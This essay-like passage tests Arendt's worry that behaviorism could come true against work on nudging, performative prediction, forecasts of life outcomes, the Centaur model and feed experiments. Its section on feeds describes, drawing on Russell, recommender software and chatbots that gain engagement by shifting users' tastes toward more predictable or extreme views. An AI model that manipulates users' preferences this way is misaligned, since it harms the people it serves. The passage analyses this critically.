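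Critics of nudging mostly object to manipulation or lost autonomy, and they rarely mention Arendt. Zuboff connects nudging to Arendt, but only briefly. She counts nudges among the things Skinner anticipated in 1953, when he suggested improving bonuses and schedules of pay. She also writes that the new power lends credibility to the behavioral economists' hypothesis about "the frailty of human reason by making it so". This is Arendt's claim applied to behavioral economics instead of behaviorism.

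The rest of the argument can be drawn from Arendt. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge partly as something that "alters people's behavior in a predictable way". Whoever designs a default relies on people staying as inattentive as usual. A government that wants its citizens to save more could make the case in public and risk losing, but if it changes the default, it may not have to convince anyone. After decades of this, citizens would have had little practice in judging such questions, and a theory that portrays them as creatures of habit would fit them better than it first did.

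Thaler and Sunstein reply that some arrangement of choices is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put the food in some order, and any order, even a random one, affects what people eat. A nudge also leaves every option open, so anyone who wants the cake can walk past the fruit and take it. They add that officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

The first part of this reply sounds like Skinner's case for deliberate control. But Skinner rejected the idea of an inner person who freely chooses, while Thaler and Sunstein's argument depends on someone who can choose to walk past the fruit. Their reply is convincing against the charge of coercion, but it does less to answer the worry about practice, because an open option gives people little practice in choosing if hardly anyone considers it.

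Arendt's own categories, however, weaken the case against a pension default. Providing for old age belongs to what she called the household, and she would not have expected to find action there. An employee spared an evening of paperwork could go to a tenants' meeting instead. Her argument is stronger against nudges that affect whether people vote, protest or speak up.

### Feeds that make their users predictable

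A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will click, watch or buy and selects what to show accordingly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes Arendt's point about such systems without drawing on her work. Suppose a company's software learns by trial and error to get as many clicks as it can. It can do this by finding out what each user likes and showing more of that, but Russell points out that it can also get more clicks by changing what the user likes, because a more predictable user is easier to supply with things he will click. He suggests that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so the software may push users toward the extremes. No one at the company has to want this or know about it, which makes it a rather pure case of what Arendt called rule by nobody.

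Suppose a man watches cooking and politics videos, and at any moment is equally likely to want either. Software can predict his choice correctly only half the time, however much data it has about him. If weeks of exposure to politics videos change his tastes so that he wants politics 90 percent of the time, the software can be right 90 percent of the time by always predicting politics. Its accuracy improves because his tastes have changed, without any new information about what they were before.

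Whether the software has an incentive to do this depends on the period over which its makers reward it for clicks. Suppose the man dislikes the extra politics at first and clicks on only 40 of the first 100 videos instead of 50, but then clicks on 90 of the next 100. The total is 130 clicks, compared with 100 if the software had left his tastes alone. A system built to maximize clicks over several months would show him the extra politics despite the early loss, while one built to maximize the next click would not, though it might still change his tastes by accident. A chatbot trained to keep people coming back also has an incentive to change their tastes if doing so brings them back more often in the long run.

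Performative prediction is prediction that changes the conduct it predicts. Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave it a mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020), again without Arendt. They measure how badly a model does by its performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model in use, z is what a person actually does, and ℓ is the size of the model's error. D(θ) is the pattern of conduct that arises when people live with that model, and E is the average over that pattern. Standard machine learning assumes that the pattern stays the same whichever model is in use. Because θ appears twice in the formula, the error can fall either because the model fits people better or because people change to fit the model. If a wrong guess counts as an error of 1 and a right one as 0, the risk in the toy case falls from 0.5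 to 0.1, entirely because people change to fit the model.

Perdomo and his colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the conduct it brings about. "Always politics" is stable because once the man prefers politics nine times in ten, an engineer who retrains the software on his recent history will get the same model back. But if weeks of cooking videos would have shifted his preference just as far toward cooking, "always cooking" is stable too. The engineer will correctly conclude from the figures that he is a politics enthusiast, although the other model would have made him a cooking enthusiast and produced figures that supported that conclusion equally well.

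She could not know from the figures alone that he had changed. A man who had always preferred politics nine times in ten would produce the same 90 percent once the software had learned his tastes. To tell the two apart, she would need to know what he watched before he used the feed, or what similar people watch without it.

This is the clearest account of how a prediction about people could become true, but it does not quite show that behaviorism could. The formula includes only what people do, so it would be the same whether the feed had conditioned the man or persuaded him with good arguments. Someone whose politics have become extreme and easy to predict may have stopped thinking, as Arendt feared, or may have spent months thinking about little except politics. The Chicago options traders also moved toward a theory's predictions while thinking hard.

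## The view that the claim is mistaken, and the evidence on prediction

People can act predictably for reasons of their own, as the Chicago options traders did, so predictable conduct does not show that behaviorism is true. The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar argument against Skinner, without mentioning Arendt. Some other critics object to the way Arendt wrote about society, and others point out that people who hear a prediction can defy it. Part of the disagreement is about facts, some of which researchers have measured.

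### Obedient people still think

In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner* (1971), Chomsky grants that a tyrant who controls jobs and food can make most people do as he says. But some may refuse, and those who obey still know the difference between giving in to a threat and falling off a tower. Chomsky thinks it absurd to infer from their obedience that the person who chooses is an illusion, even where an observer can predict what most people will do. On this view, behaviorism would still be false even if everyone conformed.

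In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky explained why he thought behaviorism was false. In Skinner's box, the stimulus is a light, the response is a press on a lever, and a law connects them. Outside the box, a behaviorist has to decide what counts as a stimulus or a response. If everything that reaches the senses counts as a stimulus and everything a person does counts as a response, then nobody has shown that behavior follows laws. If only lawfully connected pairs count, behavior is lawful by definition, but the laws don't cover most of what people do.

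Skinner held, for example, that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky points out that the same person might have said that the painting was tilted, clashed with the wallpaper, or brought back last summer's camping trip. Skinner could attribute each remark to a different property, but he could identify the property only after hearing the remark, so his theory could not predict what the person would say.

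A defender of Arendt can accept nearly all of this. She never expected people to behave like falling bodies, and her jobholder has to agree to give up his individuality. Chomsky writes that nobody can control which property of an object a person responds to, "except in highly artificial cases". There are many more such cases now than when he wrote that in 1959. A visitor in front of a painting can say anything, but someone who sees a photograph of it on her phone will mostly tap a heart or scroll on, and the company that runs the app records little else. In that record, stimulus and response are almost as well defined as in Skinner's box.

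She may still be thinking about the camping trip, so Chomsky is right that behaviorism would remain false as an explanation of what she does. But a theory that ignores her thoughts could still come to describe most of what anyone records about her, which is closer to what Arendt feared. Chomsky also believed that, in real life, the probability of any particular response is too low to be useful for prediction. That factual claim has held up less well than his argument about explanation.

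### Who is making people conform?

Pitkin named her book about Arendt's concept of the social *The Attack of the Blob* (1998), after a horror film. According to Knutson's review, which has the same title, Pitkin was surprised that a thinker who mainly wanted to teach people that they can act wrote about society as if it were a monster from outer space, "intent on debilitating, absorbing, and ultimately destroying us". Pitkin blames this partly on Arendt's grammar, because Arendt turned the adjective "social" into a noun and then credited the noun with things that people had done.

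This is a serious problem for the claim about behaviorism, because if "society" makes people conform, Arendt's account of how behaviorism could become true already treats people much as a behaviorist does, as things moved by outside forces. Attributing conformity to "society" also leaves readers with no particular people to argue with or vote out of office.

Canovan gives a partial answer in her introduction to Arendt's book. She says that Arendt, unlike Marx, traced modern society to the unintended effects of particular human actions, especially the seizure of church and peasant land during the Reformation. Peasants who had owned a piece of the world became day laborers, and land became capital. Nobody planned this result, but the people who took the land could have done otherwise. Canovan adds that people still can, and gives the revolutions of 1989 as an example. Her answer addresses where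 the social came from more than who kept it going in 1958.

Hyvönen (2014), in *Tentative Lessons of Experience*, replies directly to Pitkin, arguing that Arendt wrote essays rather than a system. He says she used "the social" as a tentative label for several practices and attitudes, including bureaucracy, mass society and the manners of high society, that have only a family resemblance. This reading answers the charge that she believed in a monster, but it weakens the claim on page 322, which depends on a single trend across modern society. Loosely related practices can change in different directions at once, as when manners relax while paperwork grows.

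Pitkin's objection to Arendt's wording is fair. It suggests that anyone who thinks behaviorism is coming true should say who is changing whom, and how. Arendt does not explain this on page 322, as Schwartz does in his history of the factory.

### Forecasts that prevent what they forecast

Unlike a stone, a person can hear a prediction about herself and act against it. A woman who hears that she is about to order tea can order coffee instead. If she is determined to defy predictions, no prediction that she hears in advance can be right.

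Dupuy's *Science without Philosophy*, an article on big data, discusses several forecasts that undo themselves. In Voltaire's *Zadig*, a hermit kills a young man because it is "written" that he would have murdered his aunt within a year, so he never murders her. The French traffic service Bison Futé can predict only how bad the jams will be if drivers ignore its warnings. PredPol, a Californian company, sold software that sent police to places where it predicted crimes. The software got credit whether an officer caught a burglar or nothing happened, since in the second case the officer's presence had presumably scared the burglar away.

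Dupuy also quotes a passage from *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, Arendt's 1963 book on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Eichmann's excuse was that he was a mere functionary whose job anyone could have done. Arendt compares him to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says he did only what was statistically expected. She evidently thought a person can be part of a predictable total and still be free to act otherwise.

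The objection works for individuals who hear the prediction and care about it, but companies rarely tell users what they have predicted. A feed just plays the next video. And a public forecast about a crowd can still come true. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecaster can allow for people's reactions. Suppose that 80 percent of drivers would set out on Saturday if the radio forecast an empty road, and that fewer go as the forecast rises. If the radio says that a share x will drive, the share that actually drives is

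0.8 − 0.6x

If the radio forecasts that 80 percent of drivers will set out, only 32 percent do, but a forecast of 50 percent is exactly right. Whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will stay correct after it is announced, so the total is predictable even though each driver remains free to defy the radio. Dupuy's paradox is therefore a bigger problem for Skinner, who wanted to predict and control individuals, than for Arendt, who wrote mainly about populations.

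### Predicting a life

The sociologist Matthew Salganik, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, later helped run the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to see how well anyone could predict what happens to individual people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports the result. The contest used a study that had followed thousands of American children from birth. The organizers gave 160 teams the data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, such as school grades and eviction. The best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple model with four variables.

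Because the six outcomes might have been an unlucky selection, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The easiest outcomes to predict included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other. A model with a single variable usually did almost as well as the more complex ones.

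Arendt would have been interested that, in these results, outcomes that concerned only a parent were more predictable than those that concerned only the teenager, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. Perhaps adults have settled into routines, although Cantrell and colleagues say that their design does not let them separate this explanation from other differences between parents and children.

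These studies used data on a few thousand families, but governments and large companies have far more. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, tested whether more data improves prediction. They asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used official records on about six million people, covering income, work, housing, family and neighborhood. Others used a survey that had outcomes for only 1,382 people but included questions about health, values and plans.

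| | Best model from official records | Best model from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual parents it identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted births that happened | 55% | 91% |
| F1 score, which combines the two (1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates the survey model's score. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the model scored between 0.63 and 0.68, still no worse than the model with millions of records. Much of the survey model's advantage came from asking people whether they intended to have a child. A model that used only this answer scored 0.64 and beat most of the entries. Two of the leading models did substantially worse when the researchers removed people's intentions, and nothing else in the survey made up for the loss.

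This result is awkward for behaviorism and data behaviorism. Both try to do without people's own accounts of what they intend to do, yet here those accounts were the most useful information. A behaviorist could reply that answering a survey is also behavior, but that would bring intentions back into the theory and merely relabel them as behavior.

Some of what the models missed, though, was chance rather than freedom. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chances of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception, and estimated that these alone would limit even an ideal survey model to a score between 0.86 and 0.94. A couple who try for a baby for three years without success are unpredictable, but they have not begun anything new in Arendt's sense. A woman everyone expects to speak at the tenants' meeting may still be acting in that sense when she does. Low scores are evidence against the idea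 that anyone can forecast individual lives, but they do not measure how much people still act in Arendt's sense.

Some predictions have been more accurate. *Large language models predict cognition and education** used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and found that software could predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as their teachers could, or better. Skill with words is fairly stable and shows in an essay, so this may be easier than predicting an eviction.

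### Predicting the next choice

Prediction works much better in the psychology laboratory. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe a model called Centaur. They started with a large language model, which is software that learns to predict the next word of a text, and trained it further on written versions of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the models that psychologists had built for particular tasks.

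*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical study, examines one of these tasks. A participant picks one of two options, which usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and then picks again for a possible reward. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, like Skinner's rats. Others work out which option leads where, and plan. Centaur's average error on this task was 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically gave a probability of e^(−0.51), or 60 percent, to the choice a person made, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When Centaur made its own choices, it produced a mixture of repeaters and planners much like the human one, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning.

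Successful prediction therefore does not show that behaviorism is true of the people predicted, some of whom were planning. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur as a step toward a model of "behavior *sans* cognition" and compare it to American behaviorism. They object that it could fit almost any regular data, including patterns that no human shows, such as memories that become easier to recall over time. A theory of the mind should rule out such patterns. Watson might not have objected, since he wanted prediction without introspection. But Centaur's underlying language model was first trained on an enormous amount of writing in which people explain what they want and why, so Centaur did not learn from stimuli and rewards alone.

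Centaur's success is compatible with the failures to predict whole lives because the problems are so different. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models of Human Behavior* (2026) describes a Centaur experiment as a loop in which the model receives the instructions and all the choices so far, then supplies the next choice. The options are few, the rules are fixed, and the model has learned from many people in similar situations. The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge had to predict outcomes six years ahead, which new schools, new neighbors, illnesses and other people's decisions could affect in the meantime.

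Small errors also add up. Suppose a model predicts each of a girl's decisions correctly nine times out of ten, and each decision determines what she must decide next. The chance that it gets ten in a row right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Errors that do not build on one another can cancel out, which is probably why Cantrell and colleagues found scales that combine several answers somewhat easier to predict than single answers. Long forecasts are also limited by the assumption that the future will resemble the past, which is safer for the next thirty seconds than for the next six years. Sætra (2018), in *Science as a Vocation in the Era of Big Data*, finds this limitation in any purely descriptive use of data.

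A company that sells advertisements mostly needs to predict what a user will do in the next thirty seconds. It can be very good at guessing her next click but hopeless at guessing whether she will lose her home, and only the first skill earns it money.

### How far nudges move people

Predicting people and steering them are separate abilities, and published research long made steering look easier than it is. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos compared nudge trials published in academic journals with the complete trial records of two American "nudge units", which test nudges for government agencies. The published nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points in the 126 government trials, which covered about 23 million people. Publication bias was the main reason for the gap. Journals are more likely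 to publish striking results, which small studies often produce by chance.

There was a similar dispute over a larger collection of studies. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 of them and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which is respectable for a change that costs almost nothing. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) replied in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* that the average falls to 0.04, with a margin of error that includes zero, after adjusting for unpublished studies. The true average is probably small but above zero, since the government trials had no such missing studies and still found an effect. Effects also differ widely between kinds of nudge, and defaults tend to work better than reminders.

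Even the effect of defaults can fade. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and estimated that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only about 0.6 percent of income. Many employees later changed jobs and withdrew the money.

These numbers are evidence against the idea that nudges can control individuals, but nudges can still have predictable effects on populations. An effect of 1.4 percentage points on 23 million people changes what about 320,000 of them do, and an official can count on roughly that total without knowing who they will be. Arendt's picture of mass society requires nothing stronger, although getting people to renew a license on time falls far short of ending human spontaneity.

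### What feeds do to their users

Russell worried that a recommender system could make people easier to predict by changing what they want. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) reports the most relevant test, an experiment in which Spotify randomly gave some users podcast recommendations based on their own listening history and gave others the podcasts most popular in their demographic group. Personal recommendations increased podcast listening by about 29 percent. They also made each person's choices about 12 percent less varied, but users became less alike, and the choices of all users taken together became about 6 percent more varied. This fits Zuboff's personalized control better than Arendt's conformism.

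A narrower menu would narrow what people play even if their tastes stayed the same, so the experiment does not show that tastes changed. However, the researchers did find some effect on what users played from parts of the app that the experiment had left alone, which hints at a change in taste.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a more lasting influence. In 2023 they randomly assigned about 5,000 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to its algorithmic feed or to a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithm used the site more and moved toward conservative positions on several current issues, but their party loyalty did not change. Those who switched away from it did not move back, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the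 chronological feed. Users chose whom to follow, but the algorithm had strongly influenced those choices.

Other results are weaker. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and gave nearly 9,000 people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. The slant had little effect on their opinions, but they used the site only briefly, and Russell's argument is about months or years. Together, the experiments show that feeds change what people see and sometimes what they think, but none measured whether users became easier to predict.

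### Is predictability rising?

Arendt's claim is about change over time, so a single measurement cannot test it. A score of 0.76 for predicting births today does not show whether researchers could have done better or worse in 1958. No study discussed here measures whether people have become more predictable.

Experiments on conformity do not suggest that people have become more conformist since Arendt wrote, at least when judging lines among strangers. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after his confederates had all given the same obviously wrong answer. His subjects went along with the group about a third of the time. Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, analyzed 133 experiments of this kind and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. But Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social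 influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland and again got wrong answers about a third of the time.

Researchers can now test this directly. Sivak and colleagues point out that researchers could repeat their contest with later groups of Dutch residents to see whether births become more or less predictable. They would need to use the same kinds of records and the same methods each time, since otherwise better software could make people seem more predictable. The Dutch records go back to the mid-1990s, so researchers could also run the test on earlier groups, from before smartphones and personalized feeds.
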